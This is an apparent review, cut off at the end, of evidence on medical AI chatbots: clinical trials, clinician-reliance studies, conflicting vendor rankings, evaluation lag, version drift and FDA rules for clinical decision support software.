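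A modest benefit could still be worthwhile. The best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. If that is right, Penda would avoid about 2,000 failures across its 400,000 annual visits. GPT-4o cost four cents per patient, so each avoided failure would cost about $8 in model fees. Building the software, maintaining it and coaching staff would cost extra.

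The trial's estimate of harm is also imprecise. The adjusted odds ratio for admission or death was 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the odds could be almost twice as high with the tool. According to the abstract, the assistance "was safe", but according to the discussion, the trial could not rule out rare harms.

A hospital or research team could get an answer from fewer patients by studying a group in which bad outcomes are common. Where treatment fails for 20% of patients, detecting the same relative reduction, to 15%, takes only about 900 patients per group before adjusting for clustering. Agweyu and colleagues cite two other randomised trials published in 2026, one of a chatbot for the handover from primary to specialist care and one of a primary care chatbot designed with the local community. The Nairobi result may not apply to other uses of these models, or to models newer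 than GPT-4o.

### Better notes and much the same prescriptions

The Kenyan panel also rated 2,000 of the trial's records, again without knowing which group each came from. The odds of a higher rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were each about 1.7 times as high in the AI group as in the other group. This is good evidence that AI Consult improves what clinicians write. The researchers found much less change when they counted specific decisions.

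| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Feverish patients given antibiotics | 110 of 145 (76%) | 135 of 170 (79%) |
| Antimalarials given without a positive test | 6 of 30 (20%) | 7 of 29 (24%) |
| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) |
| Of these, started on treatment | 23 of 132 (17%) | 36 of 153 (24%) |
| Young children assessed and diagnosed as malnourished | 49 of 130 (38%) | 43 of 120 (36%) |

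None of these differences was statistically significant. Some of the groups are too small to show much. The group for new diagnoses of high blood pressure is not too small, and the tool produced no increase in that group.

Part of the explanation may be that clinicians could copy AI Consult's suggestions straight into the record. Raters might then have been marking a plan that GPT-4o wrote and the clinician accepted, but that the patient may not have received or followed. Care may also have improved across many other conditions that nobody counted separately. Prescribing probably did change somewhat, because spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents per patient lower in the AI group. That saving was more than the cost of the model, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the main results, which makes it weaker evidence.

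The earlier Penda study includes one check on whether ratings of notes are a good proxy for patient outcomes, and the result was the opposite of what would be expected. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients sought care elsewhere after a clinician had prescribed an inappropriate medicine, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones, probably because people who had come for an antibiotic and got one went home satisfied. This does not show that the ratings were wrong, but a hospital that judges a tool by how many patients seek further care could end up rewarding inappropriate prescribing.

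AI Consult also cannot help much if clinicians disregard it. The panel reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. At least 150 of the 232 rejected alerts were sound, because only 82 of the 1,000 fell short of that rating. The panel thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases, which must include many where the clinician followed only part of the advice.

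Clinicians in the trial received no extra incentives to heed the alerts. The trial is therefore a fair test of what happens when a clinic installs the software and does nothing more, but it may understate what the tool can do with coaching. Clinicians in the earlier study had also learned to avoid triggering red alerts. If the new randomisation put some of them in the control group, their better habits would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

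Some benefits might not show up within 14 days. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate. Njeri listened to his chest, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. If she had diagnosed a cold and sent him home, he might well have seemed better two weeks later and counted as a success in the trial. One case doesn't show how often this happens, or how many healthy babies get needless tests because of the same alert.

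### What the doctors in Kano saw

Raters who have only the notes cannot know what a clinician missed or left out of them. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem in an experiment at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. There, 21 community health workers saw patients, wrote care plans, and could revise them after receiving feedback from a language model. The model was GPT-4, according to *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025). A physician then independently examined each patient and provided the actual treatment. Later, the physician rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The health workers' plans never affected anyone's care, so the experiment tests their decisions but not the effect on patients' health.

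The health workers said the feedback had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Three academic physicians who read the notes for 59 of the patients also preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had met the patients mostly saw little difference.

| Who judged the plans | Patients | Plans with an error before the feedback | Change after it |
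|---|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, from the notes | 59 | 63% | 16 points fewer |
| On-site physicians, same patients | 59 | 93% | 4 points fewer (not significant) |
| On-site physicians, all rated patients | 450 | 64% | 1 point fewer (not significant) |

Abaluck and colleagues chose the 59 patients because the on-site physicians had rated the original plan as especially harmful or the revision as a large change. These patients are not typical, but both sets of judges saw the same plans, and only the academic physicians found a clear improvement.

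The on-site physicians did find that slightly fewer plans left out a necessary medicine, but the number of tests they considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. There was also weak evidence that the feedback prevented a few of the most harmful plans, which would fit the idea that it helps a few patients a lot and most not at all.

Laboratory tests gave a more objective check. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whatever tests the health workers had planned. If GPT-4 had identified the right patients, the tests it prompted should have been positive more often than those in the broader screening. One of the 27 extra anaemia tests was positive (3.7%), compared with about 11% in the screening. One of the 15 extra urine tests was positive, a slightly higher rate than in the screening, but 15 tests are far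 too few to draw a conclusion.

The feedback led health workers to remove 30 malaria tests that would have been negative. This was an improvement, because they had wanted to test more than half of the patients in a season when under 3% had the disease. The feedback also led one health worker to remove a test that would have been positive. GPT-4 had advised confirming malaria with a test before treating it, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

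Hospitals usually rely on clinicians to filter out bad advice, but the health workers here were only slightly better than chance at picking the useful suggestions. GPT-4 suggested almost four changes per patient. About 53% of them would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have taken it further away. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer. The Oxford participants had similar trouble choosing among a chatbot's diagnoses. Incomplete notes were only a small part of the problem. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the physicians' own descriptions of the symptoms, its advice on tests improved a little, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

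The on-site physicians were not necessarily right. Much of their disagreement with the academic reviewers concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, which GPT-4 often flagged. The academic physicians had more training and may have been better at judging the long-term danger, but the on-site physicians may have known that a patient had come about something else and was unlikely to take tablets for years. The on-site physicians failed to order an anaemia test for nearly all the patients who turned out to have anaemia, so a plan that resembles theirs is not always good.

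### When a wrong answer has a convincing citation

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians who work in dermatology, in 21 countries. Each answered 16 written multiple-choice questions, then saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and passages from the guidelines and textbooks it cited. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

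Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they reconsidered their answers with CORA. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Some of this substantial gain may have come from reconsidering the answers at all, because no comparison group did so unaided or with a textbook.

The 23 spoiled answers deserve more weight than their number alone would justify, because in a clinic each would mean a patient who would have been better off if the doctor had not used the software. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did.

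These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. A doctor who was already unsure may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch. Even so, the finding is a reason for caution about products that advertise their references, such as OpenEvidence, because a real paper on the right disease can still fail to support the advice. Chanda and colleagues recommend that evaluations report results separately for cases where the clinician and the system disagree, especially those where the system is wrong. A buyer could ask a vendor for those results.

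### Ninety-eight patients in Boston

Google has tested its medical chatbot, AMIE, with real patients, which Google Research describes as its first step beyond synthetic cases. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) recruited people with urgent appointments at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Up to five days before the appointment, each patient described the problem to AMIE in a text chat. AMIE asked questions, suggested possible diagnoses, and wrote a summary that went to the doctor with the transcript. One hundred patients finished the chat, and 98 of them kept the appointment.

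A physician watched every chat live and could stop it under preset safety rules, but no physician had to. By the rule of three, no stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The patients were also relatively low-risk, because clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. The supervisors corrected or clarified what AMIE had told some patients. The study reports three such cases, while Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports as many as six. The result therefore shows that AMIE was safe enough to try with a doctor watching, which is what the study was designed to test.

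The chatbot AMIE could not examine patients, but its list of possible diagnoses included the final one for 88 of the 98 patients (90%), and its first choice was right for 55 (56%). Reviewers who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and the doctors' about equally, but found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and more cost-effective.

The comparison is not fully independent, however, because the doctors received AMIE's suggestions before they saw the patient and may have borrowed from them. No test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 patients, so AMIE's measured accuracy depended partly on agreement with clinicians who might have seen its answer. Halfway through, the researchers also replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because the chats had become slow. They expected little loss of quality, but the results combine two versions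 of the product.

Of the 44 doctors who read the transcript and returned a survey, 33 found it helpful in preparing for the visit, according to Live Well News. Another 16 surveys came from doctors who had not had a chance to read the transcript. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether AMIE helped patients get the right treatment sooner or recover faster. A comparison with patients who filled in an ordinary questionnaire before the appointment would have helped to show whether the chatbot added anything.

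## How long does a ranking of rival products hold?

The last assumption behind buying the top-scoring chatbot is that the hospital will get the product researchers tested. But the model can change within weeks of a test, or even during one, as with AMIE. A ranking can also mislead a buyer even on the day it is published, because a product that comes first in one test can come near the bottom in another.

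### OpenEvidence in four tests

In June 2026, Feng and colleagues compared OpenEvidence with three general-purpose models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their test, Real-POCQi, has 620 questions. For each question, a physician in the relevant specialty saw unlabeled answers from two of the four systems, in the same layout. The physician judged which answer was more accurate, more useful, better sourced, easier to verify and more complete. In total, 149 physicians from 36 American states made 1,156 comparisons.

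The main measure is the win difference, the percentage of a system's comparisons that it won minus the percentage it lost. Zero means it won as many as it lost.

| Win difference on accuracy (points) | All wins and losses | Only "much better" or "much worse" | Graders with an OpenEvidence account | Graders without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 24.7 | 9.6 | 33.8 | 22.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | 2.8 | −5.8 | −3.6 |
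| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | 0.2 | −4.4 | −4.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −12.6 | −21.4 | −16.2 |

OpenEvidence also led on the other four measures. Its lead on accuracy is clear, but much of it comes from answers that physicians found only somewhat better. When only large differences count, the confidence intervals for OpenEvidence (5.4 to 13.9) and Claude (−2.1 to 7.8) overlap. GPT-5.5 may have come last largely because its answers were short. It gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and when its answer was longer, it won about as often as it lost on accuracy.

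The ratings are also quick opinions, not checks against a reference standard. Half the comparisons took 127 seconds or less, and physicians who rated the same pair of answers agreed only modestly (kappa of 0.23 to 0.38 on four measures, and 0.09 on ease of verification).

All 620 questions came from OpenEvidence's users, who typed them during one week in June. The company helped plan the data collection, emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians and paid those who completed it. Only 1.8% responded. Feng and colleagues have no affiliation with the company, and their statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. The 52% of graders who had an OpenEvidence account favoured the product more strongly than the others did, perhaps because they were used to its style. But graders without an account clearly preferred it too, so familiarity explains only part of the result.

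The concern about where the questions came from is harder to dismiss, because OpenEvidence builds its product for the people who send them. Feng and colleagues also tried 187 questions from HealthBench, a set of test conversations that OpenAI published with scoring criteria written by physicians. OpenEvidence still came first on these questions, but its win difference on accuracy fell to 14.1.

Four days before the survey began, *Nature Medicine* published the opposite result, from Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all beat OpenEvidence and a rival, UpToDate Expert AI, on three tests. Some of the gaps were tiny on 500 MedQA exam questions, where Claude beat OpenEvidence by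 three questions (90.2% to 89.6%). The gaps were large on 500 HealthBench items, where GPT-5.2 scored 88 out of 100 and OpenEvidence scored 62.6. In the third test, a blind review by 12 physicians of answers to 100 real questions from clinicians, the two clinical tools did about as well as the AI summaries in Google's search results.

Those 100 questions came from an institution's ChatGPT service, according to Feng and colleagues. So each team took its real questions from people using one of the competing products. Doctors may well choose a tool to suit the question. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, quotes the Boston physician Adam Rodman, who looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. If many doctors do the same, each company's records will contain more of the questions its product handles well.

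But the source of the questions cannot explain the whole disagreement, because both teams used HealthBench and tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the NYU study, where a panel of three AI models graded the HealthBench answers, Gemini scored 79.3 and OpenEvidence 62.6. When Feng and colleagues had physicians choose between pairs of answers, OpenEvidence came out ahead. The grading method probably explains much of the difference. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 markedly favoured its own answers when used as a judge, and Spichak reports that peer reviewers of the NYU study worried about bias towards general models. OpenEvidence may also have changed between the two tests, but Feng and colleagues could find no version number and could record only the date they used it.

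The NYU researchers may have had an interest in the result too. OpenEvidence says they asked for access to its software to power a competing product and that it refused. Oermann says the team disclosed its interests as the rules required.

Another company, Synduct, has ranked its own clinical assistant, DR. INFO, against rivals. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested DR. INFO on 100 conversations from the hardest part of HealthBench. DR. INFO scored 0.72, OpenEvidence 0.49, and Pathway, now Doximity's DoxGPT, 0.48. The confidence intervals are far apart, so chance does not explain the gap. But all eight researchers worked for Synduct, a language model scored the answers, and anyone can download the questions. The paper first appeared in August 2025, and the DR. INFO scores date from February 2026. Synduct could have improved its product for this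 test in between, while OpenEvidence may never have tried to.

Readers can learn little even from the benchmark's name alone. GPT-5.2, which scored 88 out of 100 on HealthBench in the NYU study, scored only 0.42 on the benchmark's hardest part.

In the Chinese benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, OpenEvidence came second overall of ten systems, with 45% of the points. Baichuan-M4, a Chinese medical model, came first with 56%. It led because of the written scenarios, which carried nearly half of the points. OpenEvidence would have come first if the scenarios had carried less than about a fifth of the points on the open-ended questions. The scoring criteria came mostly from Chinese guidelines, so a good answer based on international guidance may have lost points.

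| Test | Source of the questions | Who scored the answers | Place of OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, main test | OpenEvidence users | 149 physicians | First of four |
| NYU study, real questions | Users of a ChatGPT service | 12 physicians | Behind all three general models |
| Ravichandran and colleagues | The hardest part of OpenAI's HealthBench | A language model | Second of three |
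| Zhao and colleagues | Chinese guidelines and laboratory reports | An automated grader | Second of ten |

In three of these four tests, the questions came from the users or the home country of a product that did well. Four tests are too few to prove a pattern, but a hospital should give the most weight to the ranking based on questions most like those its own staff ask. Real-POCQi is probably the closest match for an American clinic that wants quick answers about treatment. A hospital that wants help with long, difficult cases may find that none of the four tests matches its needs.

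### Overtaken in six weeks

A buyer who finds a suitable ranking has to use it before it goes out of date, because rival vendors overtake one another with new releases, a process called vendor leapfrogging. Physicians received the Real-POCQi survey, which contained answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in mid-June 2026. By 3 August, another team was testing GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

Suppose three vendors each release a new model every six months, at evenly spaced times, and each release takes the lead. The lead then changes every two months, so if a ranking takes a year to publish, the lead will have changed six times before it appears. Real releases are less regular and do not always take the lead, but a team would still have to work very quickly to publish a ranking while all the products in it were current.

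Medical models can also fall behind because their makers build on other developers' models. *BRIDGE* (2025) found that most medical models did worse than general ones on clinical text, partly because they were adapted from models that had since gone out of date. A vendor can solve this by switching to a newer base model, but the hospital may then have a product that nobody outside the company has tested.

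### How old is the evidence?

Evaluation lag is the time between the release of the newest model a study names and the study's publication. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) measured it across the medical literature in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*. They searched PubMed for work on language models in health care from January 2023 to June 2026 and kept 11,628 records. Of these, 296 (2.5%) were "trial-grade", meaning randomised, controlled or prospective studies, and 84 were randomised trials. Models built specifically for medicine never exceeded 2.6% of the models named in any quarter.

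The researchers could calculate the lag for about half of the records. In those records, the average lag rose from about four months (1.33 quarters) at the start of 2023 to about eighteen months (6.08 quarters) in the spring of 2026.

Some of that rise was inevitable. A model that gets no further releases becomes one quarter older every quarter, so the lag would have grown even if researchers had kept studying the same models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated that with the 2023 mix of models, the average lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reached 10.92 quarters. It actually grew by 0.329 quarters per quarter, so the move to newer models offset about 56% of the expected ageing (1 − 0.329/0.753).

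The most rigorous studies were among those that tested the oldest models. Half of the randomised trials evaluated a model that was at least 21 months old at publication, compared with a median of three months for preprints, which researchers post online before peer review.

| Type of study | Tested a discontinued model family | Gave a version, access date or similar detail |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 62% | 50% |
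| Reviews | 65% | 37% |
| Comparative evaluations | 25% | 83% |
| Preprints | 16% | 77% |

The figures for trials cover only the 58 that named a model in the title or abstract. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that half of the randomised evidence cannot be traced to a particular version, but they checked only titles and abstracts, and some of those trials probably give the version in the methods section. The 62% may also be too high. The researchers grouped "ChatGPT" with GPT-3.5, so they seem to have counted a trial whose abstract says only "ChatGPT" as a study of a discontinued model, even if it used a recent one.

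### Old models or slow trials?

Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that trials lag more because of the models they test than because they take years to run. Many of the trials tested a discontinued model family. Among studies of families that were still getting new releases, trials lagged behind other studies by just 0.02 quarters, or about two days.

If this is right, researchers can do much about the problem. A team could commit to the newest model available when it registers the trial. Or it could treat the model as a replaceable part and design the trial to test everything around it, such as when an alert appears and how the clinician must respond.

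The argument is weaker than the numbers suggest, however, because of how the researchers measured the lag. They defined it as

λ = q − r

where q is the quarter of publication and r is the quarter of the latest release, by that date, in the newest family the study names. Suppose one team tested an early GPT-4 in 2023 and spent two years on a trial, while another tested the latest GPT-4 last month. If both publish in the same quarter, they get the same lag. Among current families, the measure therefore cannot detect that a trial was slow. It was also based on only 22 trials.

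The two explanations also overlap. A team may choose an up-to-date model, spend two years recruiting and following patients, and publish after the vendor has discontinued it. In this analysis, that counts as choosing an old model. The Nairobi trial of AI Consult was a careful study, but it used GPT-4o and came out in 2026, so its results describe an older model.

Slow publication also adds to the lag, even for a study with no patients to follow. In *Quality and Readability of ChatGPT and Gemini Responses to Patient Questions*, Bal Avcı, Dağtaş and colleagues (2026) tested the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Gemini (2.0 Flash) in January 2025. They asked each chatbot 40 questions, once each, about isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause serious birth defects. The paper came out 21 months later, on 30 October 2026.

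Five dermatologists rated ChatGPT slightly higher than Gemini for accuracy (4.37 against 4.20 out of 5) and clearly higher for completeness (4.39 against 3.77). Gemini's answers were easier to read, with a reading grade level of 11.2 against ChatGPT's 12.6. Bal Avcı and colleagues suggest that the choice of model may depend on whether medical quality or readability matters more. That was reasonable advice about the chatbots of January 2025, but a clinic that followed it in November 2026 would be choosing between different products. The researchers imply this limit when they tie their findings to the time of testing.

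The ranking already conflicted with an earlier study, which had found Gemini more accurate than ChatGPT on questions about the same drug. Bal Avcı and colleagues think different chatbot versions and scoring criteria may explain the discrepancy.

Another of their observations is probably more useful to a clinic now. Gemini consistently told users to consult a health professional, and ChatGPT did not. This difference is important for a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy, and a nurse could check in an afternoon whether it still exists.

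### Is an old score a floor?

A defender of old studies could argue that their results still set a minimum, because models improve. If GPT-4o explained isotretinoin well in 2025, its successors should do at least as well now.

Newer models are often better on average. Few people would expect a current model to do worse than GPT-3.5 at planning HIV treatment, and hospitals have good reason to look again at a product they rejected two years ago. But newer versions have sometimes done worse. Ravichandran and colleagues report scores of 0.46 for GPT-5, 0.40 for GPT-5.1 and 0.42 for GPT-5.2 on the hardest part of HealthBench, a medical test. That part has 1,000 conversations, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though the models may not have run with the same settings.

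Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) studied such changes more systematically in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*. They asked successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama to judge how relevant a passage of text was to a search query, and compared the results with human judgements. They kept the instructions the same and changed only the model. A hospital's AI assistant has to do something similar when it decides which of a patient's notes to read, although the task in the study was not medical.

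Only some model families improved steadily. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, exact agreement with the human judgements fell from 56% to 36% on one set of queries. With different instructions, the same change of model raised agreement from 39% to 45%. The effect of an upgrade therefore depends on the instructions given to the model. Vendors write a product's built-in instructions for a particular model, and a more capable successor may follow them differently. For example, Yu and colleagues found that some newer versions interpreted the criteria too strictly.

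A new model with a better average can also make mistakes that the old one didn't. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1, but it misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older version had got right. If an old model answers 900 of 1,000 medical questions correctly and its successor answers 930, the successor may have corrected 60 wrong answers and got 30 questions wrong that the old model got right. A hospital that had checked the old model's answers about drug doses, and relied on that check after the upgrade, would not know whether those questions were among the 30. An old score is a reasonable guess at the new model's minimum average, but it can't reliably predict whether any particular answer will be correct.

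A product can change even while its version stays the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes three faults that Anthropic reported in 2025. They worsened the performance of Claude Sonnet 4 without any change that a customer could see, and one of them misdirected up to 16% of requests. The paper also cites a study of GPT-4 in which the share of its code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. That drop overstates how much the code worsened, because a change in how a model formats its answer can stop sound code from running. But hospital software that expects a drug list in a fixed format could fail for the same reason.

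Chishti and colleagues tested seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts. A piece of code from Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one check the next day. They suspect an unannounced update, but random variation could also explain the change.

This is no reason for hospitals to avoid updates, since an old version has faults too and the vendor will eventually withdraw it. But even if the floor argument were always right, it would not show that a ranking still holds, because if every product is at least as good as it was in 2025, any of them could be the best now.

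### Four models in one product

Identifying what a study tested is even harder when a product contains several models. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Doctorina, a chatbot that interviews patients and recommends tests and treatment. Doctorina combines four OpenAI models. The older o3 acts as the doctor, GPT-5 writes the final recommendation, GPT-5 mini translates and handles follow-up, and o3-mini deals with references.

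The researchers used 150 invented primary care cases in Polish. Doctorina, eight physicians and four newer models working alone each questioned a simulated patient by text, then proposed a diagnosis, tests and treatment.

| | First diagnosis correct | Quality of proposed tests (0–100) | Quality of proposed treatment (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 86.4 | 82.4 |
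| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 70.7% | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Physicians | 57.0% | 66.9 | 61.2 |

Doctorina used the oldest models of the AI systems compared, yet it had the highest score for diagnosis and was close to the best on tests and treatment. Good software around older models can apparently make up for their age, so a buyer should not dismiss a product just because its models are old.

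However, the study does not show that Doctorina is better than Claude or Kimi. The standalone models received a one-line instruction to pretend to be a doctor, which is a weak test of what they can do. The simulated patient ran on o3, the same model that asks Doctorina's questions, which may have made their conversations go more smoothly. Separate groups of reviewers graded Doctorina and the standalone models, and they could see where the answers came from. Most of the researchers work for Doctorina or helped to develop it. Doctorina's lead over Kimi in diagnosis was 3.3 points, well within the margin of error (interval from −4.0 to 10.0).

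A close ranking can shift even without a new release. The team ran Doctorina on the cases twice. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Doctorina on treatment in both runs, by 2.9 points in the run used for the table and by 8.3 points in the other. Technical failures explain part of the difference, because the researchers chose the run with fewer of them for their main results. In 128 of the 150 cases, Doctorina's first diagnosis was either right in both runs or wrong in both.

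Nkansah and colleagues call it an untested hypothesis that swapping newer models into Doctorina would improve it. A new model could ask better questions but pass on its findings in a form that the next model handles badly. The researchers also lacked a record of exactly which build and settings each run had used. If a product's own makers cannot fully reconstruct what they tested, a hospital is unlikely to be able to confirm that it is buying the same system.

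### What outlasts a release

Scores and rankings apply only to the versions tested and should expire when those versions are replaced. A fault that many models share is likely to last longer than a performance gap between two of them, because it probably comes from something the models have in common. In the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, all ten systems made weak recommendations, and even the best earned only 25% of the points for recommendations. A hospital testing next year's models would do well to check their recommendations first, whichever vendor is ahead.

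In another example, ChatGPT's answers about isotretinoin required a reading level of about grade 12 or 13 in January 2025. In August 2026, a much newer version's answers about a bruised lung required about grade 17. The topics differ, so this does not prove that ChatGPT became harder to read, but there is no sign that progress in medical knowledge made its answers easy to read.

Shared faults can disappear, though. Early chatbots were notorious for inventing references, but the large 2026 check of OpenEvidence's references confirmed none as fabricated. An old list of failures is therefore more useful for deciding what to check in current products than for describing them.

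Findings about how people use chatbots may stay useful even longer. The participants in the Oxford experiment left out symptoms and struggled to choose among the chatbot's suggestions, and the dermatology physicians often accepted a wrong answer that seemed to have a supporting citation. A new release can't directly correct these habits. A better chatbot may work around some of them, but a more persuasive one could make physicians' misplaced trust worse. This is a reason to expect studies of users to go out of date more slowly than accuracy scores, although nobody seems to have tested this by repeating the same study with successive models.

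The methods can last too, if someone maintains them. Feng and colleagues have published their questions, answers and ratings, so other teams can repeat the test on new models. Vendors can also train on published questions, so a lasting test needs some private ones, as NOHARM has. Its questions must also leave models room to improve, which the guideline questions in the Chinese benchmark no longer do.

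Physicians' time is the biggest expense in repeating a test. Feng and colleagues say that the expense of collecting new expert ratings makes it hard to keep such benchmarks current. Using a language model as the grader is much cheaper, but that model can also change from one version to the next. Yu and colleagues studied a form of grading and found that replacing the model changed the marks even though the texts and instructions stayed the same. If a hospital retests a product after an update and changes the grader at the same time, it cannot tell which change affected the score. It has to keep the old grader or first check the new one against physicians' ratings.

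## What do regulators, accreditors and public purchasers require?

Often no regulator has checked the chatbot a hospital is considering. American, European and British device laws apply to software according to what its maker intends it to do. A chatbot sold for writing, coding and general questions therefore falls outside all three, even if half the doctors in a hospital ask it about drug doses.

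### When the FDA treats advice as a device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. In 2016, Congress exempted part of what is known as clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient's care. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria that exempt software has to meet:

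1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not direct the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions fails the last criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), by two FDA officials, gives the example of a sepsis alarm, which remains a device. Software that advises patients is also a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk products.

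The agency revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The main change concerns software that gives a single specific answer instead of a list of options. According to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), the 2022 version clearly treated such software as a device. The FDA still thinks it fails the third criterion, but will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a product can now recommend a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Vendors don't have to ask the FDA before relying on this policy, so in practice they make the initial decision about whether only one option is appropriate.

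Under the old rule, a tool that gave only the right answer counted as a device, but its maker might have escaped regulation by adding two worse answers. The Oxford participants had trouble choosing from lists like these.

For exempt software, the FDA recommends that vendors describe the data and the results of validation studies in plain language, so that clinicians can judge whether the tool suits their patients. It sets no minimum accuracy and does not review the description before sale. The guidance is not binding, but the four criteria for exemption are law.

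This approach relies on doctors to catch bad recommendations when they can see the basis for them. The dermatology experiment gives some reason to doubt that they will, because doctors often gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one.

### What a cleared product has to show

The FDA does not always require a clinical trial, even when software counts as a medical device. Many moderate-risk devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

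The FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, through this process in December 2025. Its maker describes it as the first cleared software device to use patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). The language model handles only the conversation, as Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains. A fixed algorithm calculates the dose from a plan that the patient's clinician has set.

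The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc lists "Not applicable" under clinical studies. The company submitted software tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. That is reasonable for the dose calculation, which engineers can check like any other arithmetic. But the summary does not mention a language model, so a hospital cannot learn from it which model UpDoc uses or how well that model handles a patient's vague description of low blood sugar.

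The FDA also approved some future changes to UpDoc through a predetermined change control plan. The company can make these changes without a new application if the updated software passes every test. They include adding Spanish, accepting readings from new glucose monitors and changing the maximum insulin dose that a clinician can set. None of the changes may alter the core dosing logic. The plan does not cover replacing the language model, which is the most important change for most chatbots.

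The FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on clinical evidence for software devices on 7 January, as Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports. It still refers readers to an international document with the same title.

In August, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency stresses that the paper is not guidance and does not change policy. The fullest account is *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance. Under the proposal, the evidence required would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain would rank high, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the ranking. Companies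 would have to test the finished product instead of the model alone, which would help hospitals know whether the product they are buying is the one that was tested.

### The disclosures that end on 27 December

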